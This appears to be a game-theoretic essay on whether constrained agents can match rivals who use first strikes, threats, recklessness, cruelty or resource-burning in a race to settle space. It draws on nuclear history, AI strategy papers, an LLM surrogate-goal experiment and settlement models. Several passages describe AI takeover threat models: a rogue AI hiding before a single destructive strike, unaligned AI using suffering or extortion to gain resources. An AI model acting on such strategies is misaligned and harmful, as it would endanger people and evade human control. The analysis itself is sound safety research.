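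Another commenter answered that the assumption is about which strategies are available, not about imitation, and that Bob could have decided beforehand to shoot first. This is correct, but it doesn't help Bob if he refuses to shoot a man who hasn't drawn. If shooting first was the only way to win, he had no good strategy even in principle.

The disadvantage of firing second in a duel depends on how reliable each shot is. Suppose each shot hits with probability q, and two men take turns firing until one is hit. The man who fires first wins with probability 1/(2 − q), and his opponent wins with probability (1 − q)/(2 − q).

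| Chance that a shot hits (q) | Fred, who fires first | Bob, who fires second |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Bob's chance of winning is always (1 − q) times Fred's, so the payoff gap between them is q. A first-mover window is a period when q is high and at least one side can shoot.

The commenter who proposed the duel was worried about a rogue AI that hides from the 99% of the world that opposes it and then destroys everyone in one strike. He thought technology favoured attack so heavily that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of success, but he gave no calculation. On this view, people fail to strike first because they don't know they have an enemy, rather than because they have moral objections.

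A rival that cares about the distant future has another reason to strike. *Economics of Conflict* (Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which longer time horizons lead to open conflict instead of settlement. Suppose two equal sides share an income of 100 a year, and each spends 10 a year on arms, leaving each with 40. A war would cost each side a one-time 30, and the winner would receive the whole income from that year on without having to arm. Over one year, peace is worth 40 to each side and war is worth 20 on average. Over ten years, peace is worth 400 and war 470.

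### Deterrence and detection

A constrained agent can try to make a first strike unprofitable by keeping weapons that would survive it. Suppose a successful strike gains the attacker G, retaliation would cost it L, and the victim's weapons survive with probability u. Striking has a negative expected payoff when

u > G / (G + L)

If an attacker would lose nine times as much from retaliation as it could gain from a strike, a chance just above 10% that the defender's missiles survive is enough to deter it. The defender doesn't need to win the war or even protect its cities. The difficulty of stopping missiles can also help the defender, because its own missiles are equally hard to stop.

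The defender has to pay to maintain submarines or hidden launchers for as long as the danger lasts, and a peaceful rival may see them as a threat. Retaliating against cities is also morally objectionable because it kills people who had no part in the attack. An agent that rules this out must threaten the attacker's forces and leaders instead, which requires more accurate weapons, and it can't bluff if it also refuses to lie.

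Deterrence doesn't work on an attacker that doesn't mind retaliation or that nobody can identify, such as the anonymous maker of a virus. It is also too late to start building a retaliatory force once a rival can destroy everything in one strike.

Early detection helps most against a hidden enemy. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret weapons project. If the project takes two years, they have a 71% chance of finding it before it is finished, but only 26% if it takes six months. They must also find it early enough to act. Watching everyone is expensive and intrusive, but an agent can use satellites, pay informants openly or make inspections a condition of trade without deceiving anyone.

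### Hardening, dispersal and treaties

Hardening means building things that survive an attack, and dispersal means spreading them out. In the duel, either would lower q. If a strike destroys any given site with 90% probability, a defender with one site has a 10% chance of keeping it. With ten sites, the chance of keeping at least one is 65%, and with 50 sites it is 99.5%. This assumes that the sites survive or fail independently, but a flaw in software they all use could disable every one.

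Dispersal is inefficient because 50 small laboratories usually achieve less than one large laboratory with the same budget. It also takes years, and a rival who notices the construction may attack before it is finished. But unlike a retaliatory force, shelters and spare sites threaten nobody, so almost any set of constraints permits them.

A treaty can forbid the weapons that make a first strike possible. Each side pays for inspections, gives up some secrecy, and still risks the other cheating. A constrained agent has less to offer in negotiations, because a rival who knows its rules already expects it not to attack first. It can still offer other things, such as money, technology or limits on its defensive forces.

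The rival may also be more warlike than its interests require. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) studies evolutionary selection in small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. The preferences that survive lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that ordinarily self-interested players would accept.

Treaties are easiest to reach while neither side can win with a single strike. Once one side can, it has little reason to sign.

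### Striking at the last moment

Many rules against aggression allow someone to strike an opponent who is about to attack. Under such a rule, Bob may fire when Fred reaches for his gun, which restores part of Bob's chance. These rules normally forbid preventive war, which aims to stop a threat that might develop years later.

Pre-emption is dangerous because a side may attack in the mistaken belief that the other is about to. Suppose the prize is worth 100, peace would split it equally, and war would destroy half of it. With q = 0.8, peace is worth 50 to each side, striking first is worth 41.7 and being struck first is worth 8.3. Both sides prefer peace, but a side does better on average by striking first if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to attack. In general, this threshold is 1 − q.

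If the chance of an attack is 50%, a constrained agent that requires much stronger evidence before striking will wait. Waiting is worth 29.2 to it, 30% less than striking. But striking whenever the chance reaches 20% would mean starting a war against an innocent opponent up to four times in five. A threshold constraint might permit this to avoid so large a loss, though the war would mostly harm people who had done nothing.

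Each side's fear also increases the other's, since each has more reason to strike when it knows the other is afraid. Hardening reduces the danger for both. If it lowers q from 0.8 to 0.2, an attack has to be 80% likely before striking first is the better choice. Pre-emption is useless when an attack comes without warning, or when the defender can't locate the attacker in time.

### The American nuclear monopoly

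The United States had what looked like a clear first-mover window from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. During those years it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had by far the strongest economy. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a Europe in ruins, a Britain close to financial crisis and a Soviet Union struggling to rebuild.

Advocates of preventive war argued that any war would be far more destructive once the Soviet Union had enough bombs and aircraft, so it was better to fight early or use the threat of war to prevent Soviet rearmament. Gentile reports that the idea of striking an enemy that seemed to threaten the United States with strategic air attack became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning.

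Preventive war also had civilian supporters. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins concludes that the philosopher publicly supported a form of it in the late 1940s to force the Soviet Union into a world government. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* disputes this, arguing that Russell recommended a conditional threat whose purpose was to prevent war. The difference matters more for Russell's reputation than for an agent that refuses to threaten aggression, since both plans would break the agent's rules.

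The United States rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds. According to Gentile, it went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first, and leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it. Some spoke more openly in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* reported that Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested the country consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for proposing an attack, and President Truman stopped official discussion of the subject.

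Military weakness was another reason the United States didn't start a preventive war. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have occupied much of western Europe. NSC-68, the policy paper that officials gave Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds.

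In terms of the duel, q was much lower than the word "monopoly" suggests. The bomb could kill millions of people but could not yet reliably end the contest. But the number of weapons was growing quickly, so q might have been much higher a few years later if the Soviet bomb had taken longer.

The United States tried several of the permissible replacements instead. In 1946 it proposed placing atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States then relied on deterrence and alliances. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes bombers with atomic weapons as the main American striking force, and Britain and many western European countries as expected allies. American aid helped western Europe recover, and the North Atlantic Treaty followed in 1949. NSC-68 then called for much higher military spending.

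### Substitutes or luck

After giving up its nuclear monopoly, the United States remained the world's largest economy, its main allies stayed independent, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a war between the two countries. This supports the claim that alliances, growth and deterrence can achieve nearly the same result as a forbidden attack. They may even have been better, since the attack might well have failed.

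But a peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the policy was safe. If the risk of nuclear war was 2% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 40 years was 45%. If the risk was only 0.1% a year, the chance was 96%. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely in 1949 should still have given the higher one about a one in three chance in 1989. If the higher estimate was right, the policy had a 55% chance of ending in nuclear war over those 40 years and would hardly count as a near-substitute.

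The United States was also a poor example of a constrained agent. It had destroyed two cities in 1945 and planned to destroy many more if war came. MacKenzie argues in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* that neither American nor Soviet planners were ever satisfied with weapons that served only to deter a nuclear attack. If he is right, some of the success attributed to deterrence may have come from preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, or from threatening to start one.

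The American nuclear monopoly is most worrying from the Soviet side. For four years the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to reply with, and it was protected by its large army, the shortage of American bombs and American reluctance to attack. A constrained agent that falls behind a rival without scruples could count on only the first two, because scruples would not hold the rival back.

### Advanced AI

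People disagree about whether advanced AI will create a window of this kind. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage a state close to dominance in AI, using methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect the threat of it to deter takeover attempts.

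Sabotaging a rival's AI project might close the first-mover window, but a strict rule against aggression forbids it. A rival that is training a powerful AI hasn't yet attacked anybody, so destroying its data centre is closer to preventive war than to self-defence. A constrained state could make such sabotage permissible by getting the rival to agree to it beforehand, for example in a treaty that lets inspectors shut down projects above a certain size. Sabotage may also come too late if the rival can hide its project or quickly move it elsewhere.

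Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical about a first-mover window in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, also from 2025. They accept that AI could make submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find, but doubt that it would soon give any state the confidence to attempt a disarming strike. The attacker would have to succeed almost completely on its first attempt, and the defender could respond to better sensors by hiding its weapons better. If they are right, constrained states that already have nuclear weapons, or allies who do, can still rely on a protected second strike.

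Their argument concerns nuclear forces, which an AI might not need to destroy to win. Tom Davidson's scenario, in which one country outgrows the others, involves no attack. An attacker could also use a pathogen or a cyberattack that leaves the victim with nobody to retaliate against.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that any first-mover window in cyberspace might be temporary. They expect better tools for finding software flaws to have the same effect as more investment by both sides, which could help attackers at first and defenders later. If different tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner. But defenders benefit only if they find and repair most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and a rival can do lasting damage before then. A constrained agent can shorten the dangerous period by giving its defenders the best tools first. This breaks none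 of its rules, but the agent must have those tools before the attacker does.

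## Threats, recklessness and cruelty as strategies that cannot be matched

A successful first strike leaves the victim unable to reply. Threats, recklessness and cruelty can work even against a victim who has the time and strength to reply but isn't willing to do the same. The rival gains by being ready to destroy, gamble with or hurt something the other side wants to protect.

### Half the world or nothing

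Christiano's example of a destructive threat is a minority with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% or nothing, depending on whether the minority carries out the threat. Refusing leaves the majority with more on average if the chance of destruction is below 49.5% (1 − 50/99). If the minority asks for only 10%, that threshold falls to about 9%, so a modest demand can succeed with a much less believable threat.

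Copying the threat would do the majority little good even if it had no scruples. A party that cares only about its own share would accept at most a 98% chance of destruction to raise that share from 1% to 50%, and at most a 1% chance to raise it from 99% to 100%. The minority's advantage therefore comes partly from having so little to lose.

Dividing the majority into 99 groups, as in Taylor's proof, doesn't solve the problem. All 99 could make the same demand, but at most two groups can each get half of the world, and if even one group carries out its threat, nobody gets anything.

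### Refusing to give in

A majority that hands over half its remaining resources whenever someone threatens it has less than 1% left after seven threats. It could instead announce that it never gives in, which breaks no rule against lying or threatening. If potential threateners believe this, they have nothing to gain by threatening it.

Suppose a minority has a 90% chance of threatening a majority that gives in to threats, but only a 4% chance of threatening one that refuses, and would carry out half of the threats that fail. A majority that gives in loses 45% of its resources on average, while one that refuses has a 2% chance of losing everything. If a majority that always refuses faced 35 such minorities over time, the chance that one of them would destroy the world is about one half.

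A policy of refusal works only if the threatener learns about it in time. A minority might already have built a machine that automatically destroys the world unless the minority gets half. If each side commits before hearing of the other's commitment, the result is a disaster neither wanted. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's programs, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that this transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

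Refusing to give in to a threat can't deter someone who would be happy to see the world destroyed. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something that matters to the agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

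In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob can extort money from Alice by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, she survives.

Alice may still give in, however, because she really wants to prevent the sphere. Baumann says that surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from gaining resources. Suppose the majority in Christiano's example refuses half of the time, and the minority always carries out its threat when refused. The majority then keeps 25% of the world on average. The minority would lose its own 1% by destroying the world, so a surrogate threat with the same loss to the minority would be to burn that 1%. If a surrogate goal worked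 perfectly, then on average the majority would keep 74.5%, but the minority would still get 25%.

Bob must also believe that Alice has changed her goals. Someone willing to lie could pretend, but a constrained agent has to make the change. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* argues that convincing Bob is difficult because people judge each other's goals by what they do. Alice often acts to protect her life, so Bob can see that she values it. A good surrogate goal shouldn't make her worse off when nobody is threatening her, so he has little evidence that she cares about spheres. AI systems with goals that anyone could inspect would avoid this problem.

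The sphere has to be about as attractive a target as Alice's life. If it is harder to make, Bob will threaten to kill her, and if it is easier, she will face more threats than before. The balance may shift when mining technology improves. Alice also doesn't know Bob's exact costs, so to be safe she has to make the sphere a slightly easier target and lose more to extortion. Bob might also make both threats. Baumann suggests that Alice mind larger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes by making a bigger one.

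Baumann objects to simply refusing to pay because a policy that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts it, and they would aim the punishment at what the adopter originally cared about. An ideal surrogate goal avoids this by leaving threateners exactly as well off as before.

Surrogate goals are harder to arrange for many agents. A threat to destroy the world frightens all 99 groups, but if each group adopted a different surrogate goal, the minority would need 99 separate threats to have the same effect, so it would probably threaten the world instead. The groups would have to choose surrogate goals that overlap as much as their original goals do, which Baumann considers a difficult coordination problem.

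The new goal might also be unstable. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently came up with a similar idea, thinks it fails for this reason. Baumann thinks Alice could commit to not changing her goals again, though he isn't sure how.

### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost it. The model should give in equally often to both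 threats.

Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. The model first decides whether someone is threatening the surrogate goal, then rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, matched the responses slightly more closely than the three-step method but had larger side effects. When someone might burn money without threatening anybody, fine-tuning changed the models' chance of intervening by about 9 percentage points, while the three-step method changed it by at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model.

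The experiments used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tested only how the target of a threat responds. No threatener chose between the two kinds of threat, so the results can't show whether surrogate goals would deflect threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a threatener should be indifferent between them if the model cares equally about both, and suggest making the model slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

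### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert but fear a war if both insist on annexing it. They could let their representatives bargain as they otherwise would but agree in advance to replace war with something less destructive.

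*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
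| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The extra payoff comes from another move, which gives one player 8 and the other nothing. Nobody would normally choose to get nothing, but the players can agree to use the move and share the 8. Every payoff then moves halfway towards 5, so neither player has a new reason to dare or to swerve. Both gain from the agreement even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

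A constrained agent that always swerves now gets 3 instead of 1, but a rival that dares still gets 5. The agreement preserves each side's bargaining position, including any advantage the rival gains from its willingness to crash.

The players also have to choose between safe improvements, which can favour different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements more common in randomly generated games, but tended to make it harder to agree on one. The players must then keep to what they agreed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards, such as disarmament.

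### Insuring against disaster

Ordinary insurance can help against small threats. A shopkeeper can afford to refuse an extortionist if an insurer will replace his shop, although the insurer may itself be tempted to pay the extortionist.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose roughly the reverse of an insurance contract. In a version of Chicken without the extra move, the players agree that if both dare, they will avoid the crash but pay an outsider 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as a crash would. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six should value this promise at 24/36, or about 0.67, and pay them that much in advance. The players' combined payoff rises from 5.33 to 6 on average, the most the game allows.

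Arrangements of this kind exist for almost any game without a fixed total. They require that the outsider can't influence how the players act, and that the players make no other commitments before the sale and learn nothing about each other from the price. The outsider must also survive to collect the money, so these arrangements can't work when the threat is to destroy the whole world.

### Recklessness and the button game

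The simplest way to be reckless is to skip precautions. Suppose a precaution uses 1% of each group's resources, and each group that skips it adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A single group gains by skipping it. If 99 groups decide together, skipping it would save them 1% of their resources but add about 10 percentage points to the risk, so they take the precaution, and a rival that skips it gets about 1% ahead of each of them. Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

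Recklessness works much better when other people give way to it. In a game invented by Wei Dai, A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Winning is worth 3 to each player, and a disaster in which both lose is worth 0. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets 0 if A wins.

A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options and a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

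To solve the game, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B presses. A can predict this and compares its own options:

| A's choice | What happens next | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins with a 60% chance | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins with a 60% chance | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

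A therefore surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and each player simply chooses the best expected outcome. A loses because it would rather B win than both lose, while B is indifferent between A winning and both losing. Without the buttons, A could expect 2.5 and B 1.5. The buttons double B's payoff to 3 and reduce A's chance of winning from 50% to zero.

A could copy B, since it has the same button and moves first. Pressing would give A a 60% chance of winning and B no chance, but A doesn't think this is worth a 40% risk of disaster. A would press if B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to it. Recklessness is therefore most effective against opponents who would find the reckless side's victory fairly acceptable. People who thought a rival's victory was almost as bad as extinction would have much less reason to surrender, but disaster would then be a real danger.

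A lottery might be a good substitute for pressing. If A could prove that it would never surrender, B would expect only 1.8 from pressing and would accept any enforceable lottery that gave it more than a 60% chance of winning. At 60%, A would get 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, which is better than the 2 it would get by surrendering. But if B didn't believe A and pressed the button, A would get 1.2. Trying to convince B is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than two in three.

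### Whether the total is fixed

One commenter replied to Wei Dai that the chance of destroying the prize, which puts the button game outside Taylor's theorem, matters little in the long run. The commenter argued that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about long-run resources. The commenter noted a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached.

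Wei Dai answered that large wars could also destroy much of what there is to divide, and that this possibility matters even if no war ever happens, because the more altruistic side can't copy a threat of mutual destruction. He also mentioned wasteful races to settle space, and black holes, which might become disproportionately valuable as they grow. If a resource's value rises with the square of its size, for example, two owners with half each have half as much value in total as a single owner would.

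The commenter expected negotiation to be fairly easy, since few parties are likely to have values like those of Carlsmith's locusts. Wei Dai replied that strategy-stealing fails even when negotiation is easy. The players in his game reach an outcome that neither could improve without hurting the other, but the cautious one is still worse off.

This reply seems correct, so a peaceful future wouldn't show that the cautious majority had kept its share. But the size of its loss depends on how much the rival could destroy. A rival that can destroy only 5% of the majority's resources can't extort more than 5% with a single threat if the majority never gives up more than it stands to lose, although the losses from repeated threats could add up to a large one. If people settle many distant stars, and nobody can trigger anything like vacuum decay, the contest may become close enough to unit-sum for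 approximate strategy-stealing to hold.

### Suffering as a means or a barrier

Wei Dai also suggested, in the comments on Christiano's post, that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve "suffering subroutines" (parts of a computer program that suffer) or "mindcrime" (the mistreatment of minds inside a computer). An agent that refuses to be cruel couldn't use such methods. Wei Dai added that an AI might choose them so that others couldn't copy its strategy.

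Christiano responded only to the idea of deliberate blocking, writing, "It's not clear to me whether this is possible." He didn't explain why, but there is a good reason for doubt. If a painless method works nearly as well, constrained agents can use it even if the rival adds suffering to its own method. Cruelty can therefore prevent copying only if it also gives the rival a real advantage.

The painless method is much less efficient only if some computations can suffer, which is disputed, and if that suffering is hard to remove without making the program worse. Pain is useful to people, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. But an engineer can give a robot a sensor that detects damage and a rule to pull its arm away, and it isn't obvious that the robot has to suffer to follow the rule.

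Functionalists, who think that experiences depend on what the parts of a mind do, not what they are made of, would expect a program that worked exactly like a suffering mind to suffer too, whatever hardware it ran on. To avoid causing suffering, a constrained agent would therefore need a program that did the same job in a different way, and for most jobs there are many such programs.

Some changes to a program don't worsen its performance but may not prevent suffering. Many AI systems learn from numerical rewards. If a task always has the same number of steps, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so an engineer could replace penalties between −10 and 0 with rewards between 0 and 10. This might prevent suffering if negative rewards cause it. If a system suffers whenever it does worse than it expected, the change makes no difference, because the rewards it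 expects also rise by 10.

The disadvantage also depends on how much of the work is affected. Suppose a fraction w of the rival's work involves suffering, and the painless version of that work costs c times as much. With the same budget, a constrained agent gets 1/(1 − w + wc) as much done, which gives these payoff gaps:

| Work that involves suffering (w) | Painless version costs twice as much | Painless version costs ten times as much |
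|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

If this work produces the income that both sides reinvest, the loss also compounds.

Uncertainty about which programs suffer increases the disadvantage of avoiding suffering. Suppose 1% of the work involves suffering, but a cautious agent has to use painless versions for 10% of it to be safe, and those versions need ten times the resources. The agent's shortfall in output against an unconstrained rival with the same resources then rises from 8% to 47%. A reliable test for suffering would remove most of that shortfall.

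Cruelty could also protect a rival from enforcement. If the rival filled its computers with innocent minds, a majority that refuses to kill them couldn't simply destroy the computers. The rival could also threaten to make those minds suffer unless the majority met its demands. Surrogate goals would be especially useful against this threat, because a rival that carried it out would be making platinum spheres or burning its own money instead of making the minds suffer.

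## The race to settle space

Almost all the resources anyone could ever own are in other star systems and galaxies, and nobody owns them yet. A civilisation can claim them without lying, stealing or threatening anyone. But a rival that turns whole worlds into fuel may claim most of them first if the civilisation refuses to do the same, or if it supports its citizens with resources that the rival would use to build spacecraft.

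### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who travel between "oases" such as stars. A small craft, or seed, lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

While there are plenty of empty oases ahead, each colony can expect to found this many new ones:

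G = R / (C × A)

R is what the colony has accumulated by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Settlers can advance faster by launching sooner, which lowers R, or by building faster seeds, which cost more and fail more often. At the front of the wave, they go as fast as they can without letting G fall below one, so on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony.

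Suppose a colony has enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, and one in 1,000 survives. If it keeps a tenth of its resources for its own comfort, it launches 900 seeds and leaves 0.9 successors on average. After 50 generations at that rate, its line shrinks to 0.5% of its original size. It could avoid this by staying longer at each stop, but then it would fall behind and find the good oases taken.

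If settlers' values vary and colonies act independently, after enough generations the settlers at the front will be those who care most about staying there, even if nobody wanted this outcome at the start. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggests that such a wave of settlement could have passed our solar system long ago, which would explain why the nearby stars look unused.

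In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said one would have to work out a model to see.

Hanson's later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), gives settlers more room for other goals. Hanson notes that colonists can leave a few members behind at an oasis and still stay competitive for a long time. Selection works only weakly against this because it uses a tiny fraction of their resources. If the first colonists at an oasis can repel invaders, the values of those who stay behind determine what the region is like long after the wave has passed. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least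 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued that good values would put settlers at almost no disadvantage in this race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. In Shulman's view, the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, then start creating happy lives.

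To do this, the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry extra instructions. Any probe needs an AI, star charts and a technical library, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimates that instructions to create good lives later, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to that data. Since the data might be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and variations in the distance between stars would affect the race far more than this delay.

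In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the race ends, because the expansion of the universe means that only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached. Shulman also expects the instructions to survive the journey, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors in a way that animals can't.

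The Locusts would burn enormous resources for tiny gains. They might dismantle whole solar systems for a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources where doing so made them noticeably faster, because reaching more galaxies would allow more good lives. They would have less reason to do this as the universe filled up, and none to burn the last places they settled.

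The permissible near-substitute here is to postpone doing good until the race is over. This works if the means of doing good later adds almost nothing to travel time, if settlers can hold what they have claimed once they stop racing, and if they lose little by waiting. The last condition may be easy for a patient civilisation to meet. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, cites an argument that resources could be up to 10^30 times more useful in the far future than now. The condition is harder to meet for a civilisation that also has duties to people alive today, though it could set aside its home planet for them while giving up little.

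Hanson agreed in a comment that postponement could work for settlers who controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

However, an agent can't postpone a side constraint the way it can postpone a goal. Settlers who refuse to dismantle planets with life on them must do without the fuel those planets would provide, even during the race. The loss depends on how many planets the rule covers. If one system in 1,000 has life, the settlers give up about 0.1% of their destinations and may have to take some detours.

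### Why a small difference in speed matters

Shulman's estimate of one part in a trillion matters because territory depends heavily on speed. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart at the same moment, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the faster one eventually surrounds the slower one, leaving it a sphere whose diameter is roughly the starting distance divided by the speed penalty. The table compares this sphere with a reachable region that extends about 16 billion light-years in every direction, which is close to Sandberg's figure.

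| Speed penalty | Diameter of the slower side's territory | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years | 49.9% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 billion light-years | 3% |
| 1 part in a million | 10 million light-years | Almost nothing |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | Almost nothing |

Chance could outweigh the smallest differences in speed. A penalty of one part in a billion puts the slower side only 10 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, and a few lucky landings could make that up. Luck is unlikely to make up for a 1% penalty, which puts the slower side 100 million light-years behind over the same distance.

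In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith used a 1% difference to explain why he worries about locust-like values. His locusts arrive in a new galaxy and burn it as fast as possible to reach the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wanted paperclips would consider this wasteful and welcome an agreement to stop. The locusts wouldn't, because they like burning resources. A civilisation that wants to use its galaxies therefore has to burn them too or let the locusts surround it.

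Even a civilisation that matched the locusts all the way would keep the galaxies it reached last. The outer tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27% of its volume, so a civilisation that stopped burning galaxies there would save about a quarter of them. Losing the rest is much worse than Shulman's near-zero loss, but far better than being surrounded.

Rivals could pose this danger even if they cared about more than growth. When an audience member suggested that real rivals would be more like half-locusts, Carlsmith answered that there would still be a gradient towards full locusts, since each step towards valuing power for its own sake might bring a further advantage. But he says he isn't an expert on the physics of settling space, and his conclusion depends on whether burning a galaxy really yields a 1% gain.

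### What more fuel buys

Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about this in 2026. Greenblatt thought that a very small fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more resources wouldn't win a larger share of space. He said he hadn't looked into the question seriously.

Wei Dai answered that the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as its speed approaches that of light. The probe may also have to carry fuel for braking, which makes it much heavier at launch. So, in his view, each side would keep using more energy to arrive just before the other. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same physics, because each extra unit of energy adds less speed than the last.

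Sandberg gives a formula for this trade-off. If a civilisation turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, the probes would travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The last column of the table shows how far behind a light signal they would arrive after 10 billion light-years, again ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Resources burned as fuel | Speed, compared with light | Delay behind light |
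|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 1.5 billion years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 50 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 500,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 5,000 years |

A civilisation that already travels at 99.5% of the speed of light can't go another 1% faster, however many galaxies it burns for energy. But diminishing returns alone don't settle the dispute. Moving from the third row to the fourth adds only 0.005% to the speed, yet a rival 10 light-years away that did so would confine the slower side to a region about 200,000 light-years across.

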